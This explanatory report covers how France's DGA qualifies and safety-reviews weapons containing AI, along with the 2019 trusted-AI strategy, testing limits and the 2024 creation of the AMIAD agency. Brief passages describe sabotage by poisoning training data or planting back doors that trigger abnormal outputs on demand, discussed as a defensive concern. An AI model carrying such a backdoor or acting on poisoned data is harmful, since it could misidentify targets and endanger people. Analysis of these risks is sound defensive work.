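# France's Direction générale de l'armement and trusted military AI

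## What the DGA is and how it approves a weapon system

The Direction générale de l'armement (DGA) oversees the design of weapons, buys them and tests them for the French Ministry of Armed Forces (Ministère des Armées), of which it is part. In an ordinary weapon programme, the DGA must formally declare that the design meets its requirements before the army, navy or air force puts the weapon into service. Some of these weapons now contain artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2019 the ministry's policy has been that military AI should be "trusted", meaning robust, secure, open to evaluation and under human responsibility. The DGA is partly responsible for deciding whether a particular system meets that description. Its approval procedure applies to all equipment, with or without AI.

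President Charles de Gaulle created the DGA in 1961, as the Délégation ministérielle pour l'armement, to give France a nuclear force. It became the Délégation générale pour l'armement in 1977 and took its present name in 2009. The DGA's *Vision stratégique du Délégué général pour l'armement* (2023), by its then head Emmanuel Chiva, recounts this history and lists five missions: anticipating technological change, equipping the forces, managing arms cooperation and exports, steering the defence industry, and sustaining the nuclear deterrent and the ministry's cyber capability. Equipping the forces is the main one. The defence staff (État-major des armées) plans future capabilities with the DGA, whose engineers then turn the military effects the staff wants into technical requirements and supervise the firms that build to them.

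Two of the DGA's directorates matter most for approval. The directorate for operations, maintenance and digital systems ("the programme directorate" below) runs the procurement programmes. The directorate for engineering and expertise employs the technical specialists and oversees the test centres.

DGA Maîtrise de l'information (DGA MI) is one of those centres. It occupies 100 hectares at Bruz, near Rennes in Brittany. According to a DGA fact sheet (2021), about 1,680 people worked there at the start of 2021, four in five of them engineers. Staff measure radar signatures, test missile seekers and electronic-warfare equipment on benches, and run hybrid simulations, which connect real hardware to a simulated environment. The fact sheet lists AI among the centre's digital fields and among the areas where it was growing quickly.

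The mission text that the DGA (2025) issued for the centre in July 2025 does not mention AI. The fields it lists are command and information systems, intelligence systems, telecommunications, cyber defence, electronic warfare, self-protection, navigation and missiles. Of the centre's four technical sub-directorates, two handle cyber defence, one weapon systems and one digital systems. The omission is weak evidence about what the engineers at Bruz do, since AI work could easily fall under digital or intelligence systems.

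Engineers cannot check AI the way they check other software. A machine-learned model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. A training program changes these numbers step by step until the function's outputs match a large set of examples, such as photographs labelled "tank" or "lorry". The code specifies only the arithmetic. How the model will label a new photograph depends on the numbers, which nobody chose individually and nobody can read as a set of rules, so engineers have to find out how it behaves largely by testing it. France's 2025 submission to the United Nations on military AI, *Contribution FR rapport SGNU A/RES/79/239*, acknowledges that learning techniques can give opaque results that people will struggle to trust in critical systems.

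### From requirement to qualification

The Ministère des Armées' *Instruction N° 1618/ARM/CAB sur le déroulement des opérations d'armement* (February 2019) sets out the ordinary route for a weapon system, which has three phases: preparation, realisation and use. The instruction predates the ministry's first AI strategy.

In the preparation phase, the chief of the defence staff proposes a programme after consulting the head of the DGA, and the minister decides whether to launch it. A team with one leader from the staff and one from the DGA refines the military need, compares possible designs and works out what to buy and from whom.

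In the realisation phase, a prime contractor develops the system, runs the industrial test plan and gradually builds the file of evidence that the system meets its specification. The DGA examines the test plan, and the contractor may use state test facilities. Sometimes the DGA produces the evidence itself, for instance where the contractor lacks the means or competence in a particular field, or where the system must be shown to work with other military systems that the contractor cannot have. This could arise with AI, since a firm without access to military imagery of foreign vehicles could hardly prove that its model recognises them.

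At the end of this work, the DGA formally decides whether the design meets the specified requirements, a step called qualification, and fixes the qualified configuration. It then accepts deliveries, and ownership passes to the state. The chief of staff of the service concerned, rather than the DGA, decides whether to put the weapon into service, after checking, among other things, that the chain works from end to end, that there is a valid doctrine for using the weapon, and that personnel have been trained.

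The DGA qualifies a system against its specification, so an AI system can pass without meeting any limit on recognition errors if nobody wrote one into the specification. France told the United Nations that a risk analysis at the design stage should identify the functions whose failure would have the gravest consequences, and that the requirements for development, qualification and in-service monitoring should follow from that analysis. The DGA also qualifies a fixed configuration. Retraining a model on new data changes its parameters, and with them the behaviour that the DGA tested. Under Instruction 1618 the DGA has to maintain the qualified design and manage later changes to it together with the forces. This gives it some control over retrained models, provided that someone treats retraining as a change of design.

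### The safety opinion

Qualification includes a narrower check on the safety of people and property, which the DGA calls the exercise of its technical authority. The rules are in a circular of 20 December 2024, which the DGA (2025) published the following month. This authority is the power to issue formal technical opinions, while the programme directorate retains the power to pronounce qualification.

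The programme directorate also does most of the preparatory work. It specifies the safety requirements to the contractors, compiles the safety file meant to prove that the contractors' products meet them, and answers for carrying out whatever the opinion recommends. The defence staff and the armed forces help to set the safety objectives. The technical service of the engineering directorate then judges the file. The programme directorate may consult it at four points:

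1. Before the purchase, for help in writing the safety specifications and turning them into contract terms.
2. Before design work, for an opinion on the planned route to qualification and on the evidence that the technical authority will need.
3. After the design is complete and the qualification tests are over.
4. During the system's service life, to approve an extension of that life or to assess technical incidents that affect safety.

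An e-mail is enough to start the process, and the directorate can repeat the process when the system changes. The circular uses the word "may", so asking is optional. The consequences of not asking are discussed below.

The opinion must be precise, unambiguous and intelligible to non-specialists, and it must use the same vocabulary throughout. It must state its scope, its assumptions, any outright prohibitions and the recommended limits on the system's use, including any dates when those limits begin or expire. It must also make clear who is at risk and, as far as possible, explain what could happen if users ignore the limits. The programme directorate uses the opinion when pronouncing qualification, then passes it to the military authority that will use the system and makes sure that authority understands it.

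The main safeguard is that the DGA's experts work independently of the project team once their technical unit, or "pôle", has formally assigned them to a case. The head of the unit and the experts' superiors must protect that independence. The head of one of these units signs the opinion for each programme. The experts are independent only within the organisation, since the engineers and programme managers all answer to the head of the DGA.

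The lead unit would sign for an AI system. The technical service picks that unit according to where the main technical difficulties lie, what the main risks of the next two to five years are, and what the system does. Six of the units have correspondents at DGA MI, covering cybersecurity, sensors, missiles, digital systems, systems of systems and materials, but none of the six has AI in its name. If no unit fits, the head of the technical service can still appoint one. If the lead unit cannot get a subject treated satisfactorily, it must tell the programme directorate and record the gap in the opinion, and it may add a non-binding risk analysis. This last provision may be the most useful one in the circular for a learned model whose behaviour no test campaign can fully cover.

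The circular does not contain the words "artificial intelligence" or name AMIAD, the defence AI agency, which had existed for more than seven months by then and has its own technical authority for defence AI. The circular's definitions include software, so the DGA's engineers can give a safety opinion on an AI function, but they have no rules written for one.

### Exits from the procedure

The programme directorate can choose not to consult the technical authority. It then validates the delivery itself, takes responsibility for safety, and must record the decision and the reasons in a traceable document.

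An off-the-shelf product needs no safety opinion if the DGA leaves it unmodified and intends it for the conditions its manufacturer planned for, unless the technical authority decides otherwise. The manufacturer remains responsible for meeting the relevant standards. Under Instruction 1618, a check against regulatory requirements also replaces qualification, though the forces can ask for measurements of certain critical aspects of performance if they give reasons. These rules would cover a commercial drone with built-in tracking software, but not one running a model that the army had trained on its own images, because that drone would have been modified.

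A commander in the field can depart from an opinion when military circumstances justify it, notably if doing so lowers the overall risk, but takes responsibility for that decision. The technical authority must be told, so that it can assess the effect on the system and ask for corrections to the design or documentation.

Since March 2025, purchases where speed comes first have also had a faster route, which allows at most three years from the statement of need to the first delivery. Under the Ministère des Armées' *Instruction N° D-23-005358/ARM/EMA* (2025), project teams rely as far as possible on evidence from industry. The state does minimal qualification of specific developments and none of off-the-shelf purchases. Teams must still demand evidence of safety unless they can justify an exception, and must assess the resulting risks. The DGA may respond by restricting the conditions in which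 the forces can use the system.

This trade-off is sensible for a lorry, which other customers may have driven for years, but less so for a learned model. Tests are the main way to find out anything about such a model, and the manufacturer's test data may be nothing like the conditions in which the army intends to fight. Yet one of the categories suited to the fast route is the scaling-up of innovations, which describes many AI projects.

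### Whose safety?

The circular defines safety broadly, as reducing to an acceptable level the risk that a system, whether working normally or failing in a foreseeable way, will injure, poison or kill people or damage property. The DGA then lists the dangers that an opinion generally covers, such as explosives, toxic materials, the blast from firing, the hazards of driving or flying, and direct failures of the system. The definition appears to include anyone, but the DGA says these dangers affect the crew, the operators and friendly troops close to the system.

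Suppose an armoured vehicle's camera and recognition model label a farmer's lorry as an enemy troop carrier, and the gunner believes the label and fires. The gun has worked correctly and the crew is unhurt, but the people in the lorry belong to none of the three groups. Read literally, the wording would also leave out French soldiers in a lorry three kilometres away, because they are friendly but not close.

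The programme directorate could still ask for an opinion on misidentification, because the list describes what opinions cover "in general" and the directorate defines the exact scope of each request in consultation with the technical authority. It could also specify a minimum recognition performance, which the DGA would then verify during qualification. But recognition would then be one performance requirement among others, and the staff and the DGA can agree to put cost or schedule ahead of performance.

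The farmer's protection comes mainly from international law. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Under Instruction 1618, this review is systematic. The Ministère des Armées' *Manuel de droit des opérations militaires* (2022) explains how France conducts it under a separate instruction of October 2019.

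The review is harder to avoid than the safety opinion. It also covers off-the-shelf purchases, foreign military sales and urgent operational needs, and the state cannot delegate it to a manufacturer or rely on another country's review. It excludes research not aimed at a weapon, equipment meant only for uses outside armed conflict, such as policing, and nuclear weapons, on which France entered a reservation. The defence staff and the DGA first check whether the item falls within Article 36, and they can limit this check to particular components or functions. If it does, a full legality check follows.

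The preliminary check could matter a great deal for AI. The review covers devices designed to kill, damage or neutralise "directly or indirectly". A recognition model inside a gun sight seems to qualify. Software that sorts satellite images for an intelligence officer, whose report is later used to compile a target list, is a harder case because it depends on what counts as "indirectly".

The principle relevant to the farmer's lorry is distinction, the duty to direct attacks only at military objectives. Reviewers may ask whether the weapon can be aimed at a specific military objective. The manual gives guidance systems and recognition sensors as examples of relevant features. Reviewers judge the weapon in its normal or planned use, in foreseeable scenarios, and choose their criteria case by case. The manual sets no maximum error rate. If the weapon complies, the review closes. If it would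 be unlawful in all circumstances, France may not develop, acquire or use it. If it partially conforms, the programme must alter the weapon or adopt a doctrine that confines it to certain environments or targets in order to continue. A model that is reliable in open desert but poor in a suburb would be a natural candidate for partial conformity.

However, the ministry plans a review at each change of phase, with the first due no later than the launch of realisation, when the contractor may not yet have trained the model. Much of the assessment therefore falls to later reviews. One is due whenever new components or other innovations could significantly change a weapon's effects. Retraining a model leaves the warhead the same but changes the set of things it may hit. France told the United Nations that the review applies fully to military AI but that its methods "will have to adapt" to machine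 learning, to changes in the algorithm and to reassessment after deployment. It added that repeated reviews "could" prove particularly relevant for functions that identify, select or engage targets. These statements of intent do not settle whether retraining requires a new review.

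## 2019 to 2023: the first AI strategy and the DGA's part in it

Florence Parly, then France's minister of the armed forces, set out three principles for military AI in a speech at Saclay, near Paris, on 5 April 2019: respect for international law, sufficient human control, and the permanence of command responsibility, meaning that a human commander always answers for how the forces use a system. She added that France would not leave life-and-death decisions to a machine acting outside all human control. These principles are so general that they give an engineer little help in deciding whether a particular recognition model is good enough.

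The French Ministry for the Armed Forces went into more detail that September in its first AI strategy, the *Rapport de la Task Force IA* (2019). It called for trusted AI without a "black box" effect. This trust was to rest on rigorous design and on the ministry's own ability to evaluate and certify the systems. The DGA would do much of that evaluation.

### What the ministry wanted from trusted AI

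The ministry described AI as a young and sometimes immature technology. An image-recognition network could give a completely wrong answer, or change its answer when someone altered a few pixels. As one example, the ministry cited Amazon's face-recognition software, Rekognition, which matched 28 of the 535 members of the US Congress to criminals in the summer of 2018.

The strategy gave three possible causes for such errors. The training data may not represent everything the system will encounter. The algorithms may malfunction, which is why the ministry wanted experts to examine them before they entered service. Engineers may also not have mastered the behaviour of the system's hardware and software well enough for such a critical function. The ministry was also worried about sabotage, since an outsider who can modify the training data or the model could make the system produce an abnormal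 result, possibly on demand. Ordinary testing is a poor defence against this because the testers don't know what trigger the saboteur chose.

The ministry wanted each application to have a "right level" (*juste niveau*) of trust and robustness, set by the criticality of its functions, meaning how serious the consequences would be if they failed. A vehicle-recognition model that is acceptable for sorting archive photographs might not be acceptable in a gun sight. A project team must determine the right level through a risk analysis at the design stage, a process France was still describing to the United Nations in 2025.

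The analysis can rule out a technique for a given function. A chart in the strategy sets types of algorithm against the criticality of the function, with film recommendation as the harmless example and software that contributes to flight safety as the critical one. Some combinations are acceptable, others are admissible only with special technical or organisational measures, and the rest are inadmissible in the present state of knowledge. The chart separates neural networks used alone from those with a second algorithm that keeps their behaviour within bounds. On a drone, for example, a few lines of conventional code could reject any of the network's manoeuvres below a minimum altitude, and engineers could check those lines by ordinary methods.

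Another option was to require human validation at certain processing steps. This helps if the person has the time and information to disagree. An analyst who can compare a satellite image with last week's may well catch a mistake, but a gunner who has two seconds and sees only the label and the same blurred picture the system used probably won't. The ministry did not say how it would test whether the human check worked.

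The ministry aimed to introduce certification later, once experts had written some of these requirements into standards. A trusted outside body with recognised expertise could then certify certain functions. Foreign suppliers would face requirements comparable to those for French suppliers. For critical applications such as weapons, the ministry also considered it essential to be able to audit the algorithms and any training data, and to modify the algorithms. A supplier that keeps its training data secret would have trouble meeting the audit requirement.

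The ministry also expected every operational military system containing AI to go through qualification before entering service. This went beyond the ordinary procedure, since Instruction 1618 exempted some off-the-shelf products from qualification.

### Why testing is not enough

Aviation, the car industry, nuclear power and the railways already have standards for software whose failure could kill people. The French Ministry for the Armed Forces considered these standards unsuitable for some families of AI, including neural networks, and thought that experts in critical software and AI would have to find a solution together.

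It didn't explain the mismatch at length. Under standards of this kind, developers commonly have to trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and show that their tests have exercised all of the code. In a neural network, no line of code corresponds to "recognise a lorry", and the arithmetic is much the same for every image, so a handful of photographs can exercise nearly all of the code without revealing much about the mistakes the network will make on other images.

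The ministry considered it insufficient to check only how often a model is wrong, without examining the inside of the model. The number of trials required helps to explain why. Suppose, with invented figures, that the army wants 95% confidence that a detector fails less than once in 1,000 cases. If the detector actually failed once in 1,000 cases or more often, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure would be at most 0.999 to the power *n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3,000. The army could therefore make its claim if the detector passed about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the testers wanted to allow for one failure, they would need about 4,700 trials. For a rate of one in 100,000 with no failures, they would need about 300,000.

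These numbers are manageable for photographs, but less so for missile firings. Ensuring that the samples are independent is harder. A camera filming one parked lorry at 25 frames a second records 3,000 images in two minutes, but the army learns little more from them than from a single image.

The result also holds only for conditions like those tested. A detector that passes 3,000 trials in the desert in summer may fail constantly in snow. If the army wanted the same assurance separately for four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, and both day and night, it would need 24 sets of trials, or 72,000 trials in all. It would also have to consider repeating them whenever someone retrained the model. An enemy, moreover, chooses cases deliberately rather than at random, and one who discovers that a net over the bonnet defeats the detector will put nets on all the lorries.

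This is a good reason to add requirements on the engineering process, as the ministry wanted. The ministry suggested that future standards could cover the robustness of algorithms, the preparation of training data, and how software modules containing AI are developed and tested. If a contractor has to record where and when its training images were taken, an evaluator can quickly tell whether any of them show snow. Such records don't yield a failure rate, so they can't replace trials, but they help the evaluator decide which trials to run and how far to trust the results in other conditions.

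The standards were still a long way off. France's standards body, AFNOR, had set up an AI committee in 2018, and the international work was still at the stage of agreeing on vocabulary and system architectures. The ministry planned to take part and to push the large defence contractors to do the same.

### The DGA's new tasks

The strategy placed most of the technical expertise in the DGA. An AI architect or expert was to join the team of every weapons programme with an AI module and of every preliminary study related to AI. To supply these people, the DGA had created a professional branch called Data sciences et Intelligence Artificielle. The ministry's first estimate was that it would need about 80 AI specialists in 2020 and about 200 in 2023, of whom 130 would work at the DGA. It expected trouble recruiting them because private firms were offering young engineers high salaries and early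 responsibility.

A programme manager who knows little about machine learning will not write good requirements for it, and placing an expert architect in each team addresses that weakness. The architect does not provide an independent check, however, because they belong to the team that wants the programme to succeed, unlike the experts who give the DGA's safety opinions.

The Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), France's national metrology and testing laboratory, was to provide some independence from the ministry by helping to design metrics specific to AI and the test data to go with them. The ministry promised to use these systematically to evaluate the results of the research it funded, so that it could invest more wisely, but it did not give LNE a role in qualifying weapons. A metric developed for research could later be useful in qualification, though someone in the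 programme would still have to decide what score was good enough.

The ministry planned to spend nearly €430 million on preliminary AI studies between 2019 and 2025, out of more than €700 million for AI studies and equipment together. It wanted academic and industrial research to concentrate on critical systems, where the ministry's problems resembled those of driverless cars and electricity grids.

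### MALIN and DEFALS

The DGA already had some experience measuring such systems. It and the Agence nationale de la recherche (ANR), the French research funding agency, were running competitions in which several teams worked on the same problem and took the same tests.

MALIN (Maîtrise de la localisation indoor) was a challenge to locate soldiers and emergency workers inside buildings and underground, where satellite positioning fails and nobody has installed beacons in advance. The ANR's call for entries, *Indoor Person Positioning Challenge* (2017), announced comparative evaluation in realistic environments, with three experiments over 36 months. Six teams of companies and laboratories took part. *Retour d'expérience* (Vey, 2021) describes the trials from a competitor's point of view. Three competitions, each a week long, took place between 2019 and 2021. A team had 15 minutes to set up,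 was given the starting coordinates, and then had to track a person for 45 minutes. The organisers used smoke, strobe lights and mirrors, and made the person crawl, carry a bulky object and walk on a treadmill.

These obstacles were well chosen, because each breaks an assumption that a system might rely on. A mirror misleads a camera, and a treadmill makes the legs move while the body stays in place. Vey's own team relied partly on small radio beacons that the person dropped along the way. The team found that the ground severely weakened the beacons' signal, and it changed the antenna between the second and third competitions.

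The best-documented result is from the CyborgLOC team. Renaudin (2021), in *Indoor positioning technologies*, reported that the team finished in the top two of the final, with a positioning error of 0.3% of the distance travelled. That was about seven metres on a 2.5 km route with four levels and nine kinds of movement. Renaudin also reported that methods of this type usually have errors of 0.5 to 1% on much shorter and simpler walks.

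The team's main sensor sat on the foot and measured acceleration and rotation. Software can calculate a position from these measurements, but small errors build up quickly. The software can correct these errors whenever the foot is flat on the ground, because its speed must then be zero. CyborgLOC used machine learning to recognise those moments across different ways of moving. But when the person crawled, the software detected no such moments, because the team had not trained its models on crawling. The team stopped the position estimate at that point to avoid coordinates that were far off.

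Soldiers crawl when they are under fire, so an average error of 0.3% would have been a poor guide to whether an infantry unit could rely on the device. The competition exposed this problem because the organisers included crawling. The cause was unrepresentative training data, the first cause of error the ministry names. The decision to stop the estimate is also instructive, because a soldier with no position at least knows to look for another way out.

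For DEFALS (Détection de falsifications), the ANR (2016) asked for systems that could automatically detect tampering in pictures from webcams, smartphones and professional cameras. Teams developed their systems on one collection of images, then ran them on a separate evaluation collection and sent the results to a third party appointed by the DGA. Separating the collections matters because a model can score very well on the images used to develop it and badly on others.

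One team, REVEAL, received €326,580 over 42 months, according to the ANR's *Tools for image forensics*. On its poster, CRIStAL's *Outils pour la détection de manipulation d'images numériques*, the team reported coming first in the round on detecting whether an image had been manipulated and third in the round on locating the manipulation. It attributed the third place to its model not generalising well enough to new images. The team had set out to study how the way a camera processes an image affects a detector, and its members later published work on the mismatch between the sources of training and test images. An army would meet the same problem if it trained a model on images from one sensor and used it with another.

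Another team, DEFACTO, created more than 200,000 falsified images to train its detectors and made two collections of them available to other researchers. The ANR's *Détection automatisée de la falsification d'images* reports 15 publications and five patents from the project but gives no competition score.

The teams themselves reported these rankings. The organisers do not seem to have published full results, so it is hard to know how far apart the competitors were or how the losers failed. In both competitions the DGA was comparing research prototypes, not qualifying them for use, so the organisers did not have to set a threshold below which a prototype was unfit.

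### What the ministry had built by 2023

The ministry created the coordination unit it had promised, the Cellule de coordination de l'intelligence artificielle de défense (CCIAD). It was part of the Agence de l'innovation de défense (AID), an agency attached to the DGA. The plan gave the unit about ten members to coordinate projects, follow the technology, organise training and help turn successful research into equipment. The unit had no power to approve or reject a weapon, and its head reported to a committee chaired by the head of the DGA.

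The ethics committee followed in 2020, slightly later than the strategy's target of the end of 2019. It had 18 members, from inside and outside the armed forces, and could choose its own subjects. Its opinions are advisory and public by default. One of them, the French Ministry for the Armed Forces' *Opinion on the use of artificial intelligence technologies* (2025), is about AI. Such a committee can advise on what the forces should delegate to a machine, but it does not test whether a given machine works.

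ARTEMIS.IA, a DGA programme, was meant to give the forces a French-controlled platform for storing and analysing very large amounts of data from many sources. The ministry wanted to run its AI applications on it, including tools for planning operations and detecting cyberattacks. In 2019 the ministry expected the platform to enter production in 2021 and planned to use a simpler one, POCEAD, until then. The DGA and its contractors were still developing ARTEMIS.IA in 2022.

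That year the DGA also awarded Preligens, a French company founded in 2016, a seven-year framework contract worth €240 million for AI data-processing tools. Preligens was known for software that finds and identifies military equipment in satellite images. The contract shows that the DGA could buy AI on a large scale from a young company, which had been one of the strategy's aims, but it is not evidence of the software's reliability. Neither the error rates the DGA demanded nor those it measured appear to be public.

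Civil industry also continued to research how to certify machine learning. The DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning) programme, based in Toulouse and Québec, worked on this for aircraft and other transport. Its findings are relevant to military systems but do not bind the DGA.

The strategy had called for weapons programmes to include the particular risks of AI in their safety analyses. To do this, a programme team would need to know how to describe the conditions of use, how many trials to run, what to ask about the training data, and when retraining requires a new test. The DGA does not seem to have published a guide to specifying or qualifying AI systems, though it may have one for internal use.

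## 2024: a separate AI agency and the division of authority

When Bertrand Rondepierre arrived on 1 February 2024 to lead the ministry's new AI effort, the ministry already had about 400 AI use cases. They ranged from ideas to systems in use by the forces, according to the Ministère des Armées' press kit *Sommet pour l'action sur l'IA*. On 1 May the ministry created the Agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense (AMIAD) to get more of them into service. AMIAD's slides *Journée IA et Défense* (2024) sum up its mission as putting AI into production.

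AMIAD employs engineers who build AI, and its director is the ministry's technical authority for defence AI. The DGA still qualifies weapons, so both bodies have some authority over a weapon that contains AI.

### Why the ministry wanted its own engineers

Sébastien Lecornu, then minister of the armed forces, announced the agency on 8 March 2024 at the École polytechnique, an engineering school that the ministry oversees. In *Ordre du jour*, Lecornu (2024) compared the agency to the atomic energy commission that France set up in 1945.

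Rondepierre, who had come from Google DeepMind, made a more practical case to the National Assembly's defence committee in January 2025 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2025). He said that the ministry had relied on outside contractors for decades, and that nobody can be competent in digital technology without experts who can build the products. Much of the ministry's data is secret and cannot circulate freely among firms. Some applications, above all those for the nuclear deterrent, must stay under state control. The ministry also uses AI models that others have released publicly, and it would need to manage alone if their owners withdrew them.

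In *Bertrand Rondepierre*, an interview published by the Ministère des Armées, he gave as a further reason that the ministry's ability to put AI into production for weapons had been "quite limited". The aim was to master existing technologies well enough to carry on if France lost access to some of them, not to build everything in house.

This is also a good reason to include model builders among the evaluators. An engineer who has trained a recognition model knows how easily near-copies of the test images get into the training set and inflate the score. But this does not mean that one agency should both build a model and evaluate it.

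### What changed from the 2019 strategy

The ministry adopted a new AI strategy in an instruction of 18 January 2024, and creating AMIAD was its main organisational measure. The ministry published its 2019 strategy as a full report but does not seem to have published this one, so outsiders know it only from descriptions.

A budget report that the deputy Anne Le Hénanff wrote for the Assemblée nationale in October 2024 put planned spending on military AI at nearly €2 billion for 2024 to 2030. The money was to go to the agency itself, buildings, computers, data, and the development of AI for weapons, operations and administration. The total is nearly three times the figure in the 2019 plan, but the two are not strictly comparable because the newer one includes spending on data.

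The ministry was still worried about sabotage and now spent more to guard against it. Le Hénanff lists protection against poisoned algorithms and hidden back doors among the reasons for buying ASGARD, a classified supercomputer on which the ministry could train its own models. ASGARD has been running since September 2025, according to RSIS's *France's Military AI Ambitions* (2026). Training a model in house removes the risk that a supplier has tampered with it, but someone could still have tampered with images the ministry collected elsewhere.

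Rondepierre told the deputies that commanders remain responsible for what a system does, and that AMIAD must give them the means to exercise that responsibility. If jamming cuts the radio link to a drone, he said, this could mean giving the drone clear instructions in advance about when it may fire.

The biggest change was in who does the work. AMIAD took over from the coordination unit in the AID, the DGA's innovation agency. Unlike that unit, AMIAD reports directly to the minister and develops products. It also received the power to certify AI products, which the ministry had planned in 2019 to give to a trusted outside body.

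The published descriptions neither repeat nor withdraw the 2019 rule that every operational system containing AI must go through qualification.

### The agency's powers

A decree of 23 April 2024 created AMIAD. According to Le Hénanff, its missions include running the Ministère des Armées' AI projects and acting as the ministry's technical authority for AI. The details are in the ministry's *Instruction relative à l'organisation et au fonctionnement de l'agence ministérielle*, dated 4 September 2024 and signed by Rondepierre.

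Under this instruction, the technical sub-director prepares the technical opinions and the director issues them. The sub-director also manages the AI engineers, developers and data engineers, and assigns them to the agency's projects. Alain Droniou was technical sub-director in October 2026, when Thierry (2026) interviewed him for *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »*.

AMIAD's technical arm has three sub-directorates, for technical staff, products and project delivery. Its tasks are to produce AI services, to give expert help to the rest of the ministry, notably on weapons programmes, and to "label" and certify defence AI products where appropriate. The instruction does not define the label or the certificate, set criteria for awarding them, such as a maximum error rate, or list the products that need one.

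A small unit for quality, certification and data assesses whether AMIAD's own products conform to requirements and organises the method by which the agency evaluates outside products. In one place, the instruction instead calls it the unit for "quality and certification of data", which would be a much narrower job.

### Can AMIAD judge its own work?

The checking unit belongs to the sub-directorate for project delivery, whose head is responsible for meeting deadlines, staying within resources and delivering good products.

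Suppose AMIAD develops a model that helps a gunner aim at small drones, and the army wants it for an exercise in June. In May, the checking unit finds that the model sometimes locks on to birds. The unit must report this to a superior who has promised delivery in June. If a formal opinion is needed, it is prepared by the technical sub-director, who is also in charge of the engineers who built the model. The director then signs the opinion, but also answers to the minister for getting AI into service quickly.

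The DGA separates these roles more clearly than AMIAD does. Its safety experts must be independent of the project team, and they share a superior with the programme managers only near the top of the hierarchy. At AMIAD, the checkers and the project managers share a superior one level below the director. The September instruction contains no rule like the DGA's, although AMIAD may have an internal one.

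AMIAD's arrangement has some merit, because AI experts are scarce and an agency of about 100 people could hardly staff a separate inspectorate. For a weapon, the DGA's qualification can provide a second check by people outside AMIAD, but software outside the weapons programmes may get no such check. Mistakes by the chatbot that AMIAD has already delivered for ministry staff are usually harmless, but mistakes by a tool that sorts intelligence could do more damage.

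The arrangement is harder to defend when AMIAD evaluates a product that competes with its own. Rondepierre told the deputies that he was not competing with private firms and had no reason to use his own teams if industry could supply the right quality at the right price and on time. But AMIAD decides whether a firm meets those conditions. A start-up whose detector lost to AMIAD's might ask who chose the test images. The ministry could use a third party to score the results, as the DGA did in the DEFALS competition.

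Rondepierre told the committee that the engineers who produce a system know "very exactly" what its effects are and can explain them. That is hard to reconcile with official French warnings that machine-learning systems can be fragile and opaque. His view that AI changes the kind of evidence needed for the legal review of weapons, but not the review itself, is more plausible. He also said that AMIAD audits outside tools for security and "alignment", roughly whether they behave as intended, but he did not describe the tests.

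### What stayed with the DGA

The DGA kept many of the weapons programmes and much of the AI money. Rondepierre told the deputies that the ministry had chosen not to give AMIAD all of the €1.8 billion the minister had announced for AI. The deputy Frank Giletti asked how much of the €700 million in spending commitments proposed for a combat drone in 2025 would go to AI. Rondepierre gave no figure because the drone programme remained with the DGA. He added that his agency sometimes met reluctance in such cases.

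The DGA also kept qualification and the safety opinion. AMIAD's instruction gives the agency no power to qualify a weapon or to stop the DGA from qualifying one. AMIAD provides expertise to weapons programmes and helps the DGA with industrial policy for defence AI. The AID still leads on innovation that involves AI. In late 2024 AMIAD and the AID were completing a charter to define how AMIAD would take part in the AID's procedures. Le Hénanff mentions no equivalent charter for the DGA's weapons programmes.

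No public text appears to explain how the DGA should take an AMIAD opinion into account in a qualification. Neither the September 2024 instruction nor the DGA's circular on safety opinions covers this, and the general instruction on weapons programmes predates the agency. It is therefore unclear whether a programme manager must ask for AMIAD's opinion, when to ask, or what to do with an unfavourable one.

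The existing rules allow several arrangements. The DGA could make an AMIAD certificate a contract requirement, in which case qualification would include verifying it. It could treat AMIAD's opinion as further expert evidence. The DGA unit drafting a safety opinion could also consult AMIAD when it lacked the necessary AI expertise.

The difference between these choices would matter if AMIAD found a gun sight's recognition model unreliable in towns, but the sight met every performance requirement in its contract. If the contract also required a certificate, the DGA could not qualify the sight until the problem was solved or the requirement changed. If AMIAD's finding were only evidence, the DGA could qualify the sight and leave the army to restrict its use. The ministry may have settled the matter in a classified or internal document, but a supplier reading the public rules would not know which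 outcome to expect.

### Neighbours at Bruz

AMIAD's main site is at Bruz, on the grounds of DGA MI, and houses its management, general secretariat and technical arm. AMIAD also has a research team at the École polytechnique in Palaiseau and an office in Paris.

AMIAD depends on the DGA for many everyday services. DGA MI recruits and manages some staff for it, and the DGA makes some of its purchases. These services helped AMIAD start work within months. DGA engineers who need advice about a model can also find AMIAD's specialists on the same site. But AMIAD is expected to criticise DGA programmes when necessary, even though it relies on the DGA for staff and contracts.

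The formal meeting point between the DGA and AMIAD is an executive committee that sets the ministry's AI strategy. The minister chairs it, and its members include the head of the DGA, the chief of the defence staff, and the heads of administration and digital affairs. AMIAD's director reports to the minister through this committee. The committee's stated job is strategy, and AMIAD's instruction includes no procedure for settling serious disputes over a weapon, though the committee would be a natural place to do so.

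### Staff and money

AMIAD had 105 people at Bruz on 1 January 2025, and Rondepierre expected 115 within months. According to Le Hénanff's report, the agency was to grow to 200 people in 2025 and 300 in 2026, then stay at that size. Of the 300, 250 were to work in the technical arm, including at least 200 AI engineers and technicians. That is about as many AI specialists as the 2019 strategy had forecast for the whole ministry in 2023.

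The January 2025 figure seems to be the latest actual headcount made public. The ministry opened a new AMIAD building at Bruz in June 2026 but did not say in its announcement how many people worked there, so it is unclear whether the agency has reached 300.

AMIAD's first staff came partly from inside the ministry. Rondepierre said that it had started from existing teams, including about 50 experts who joined from September 2024, and had hired another 50 to 60. These two groups roughly account for the 105. He did not name the existing teams. The AID's coordination unit is one likely source, since AMIAD took over its work, but the ministry had planned only about ten posts there. DGA MI is also plausible, given the location and the AI work it was already doing in 2021.

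Where the 50 came from affects the DGA's own ability to evaluate AI. If most came from DGA MI, the DGA lost specialists who might have joined its programme teams or examined safety files, and it would now have to ask AMIAD for help. The centre's 2025 mission text does not mention AI, which would fit such a move but does not prove it.

AMIAD's budget is even less clear. Le Hénanff put its operating budget at about €2 million for 2025. For 200 people that is €10,000 each, so it can hardly include salaries, let alone computers or large development contracts. ActuIA's *AMIAD inaugurates its research hub and signs partnership with Mistral AI* gives a budget of €300 million, probably for projects over several years, but doesn't state the period.

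### The deputies' questions

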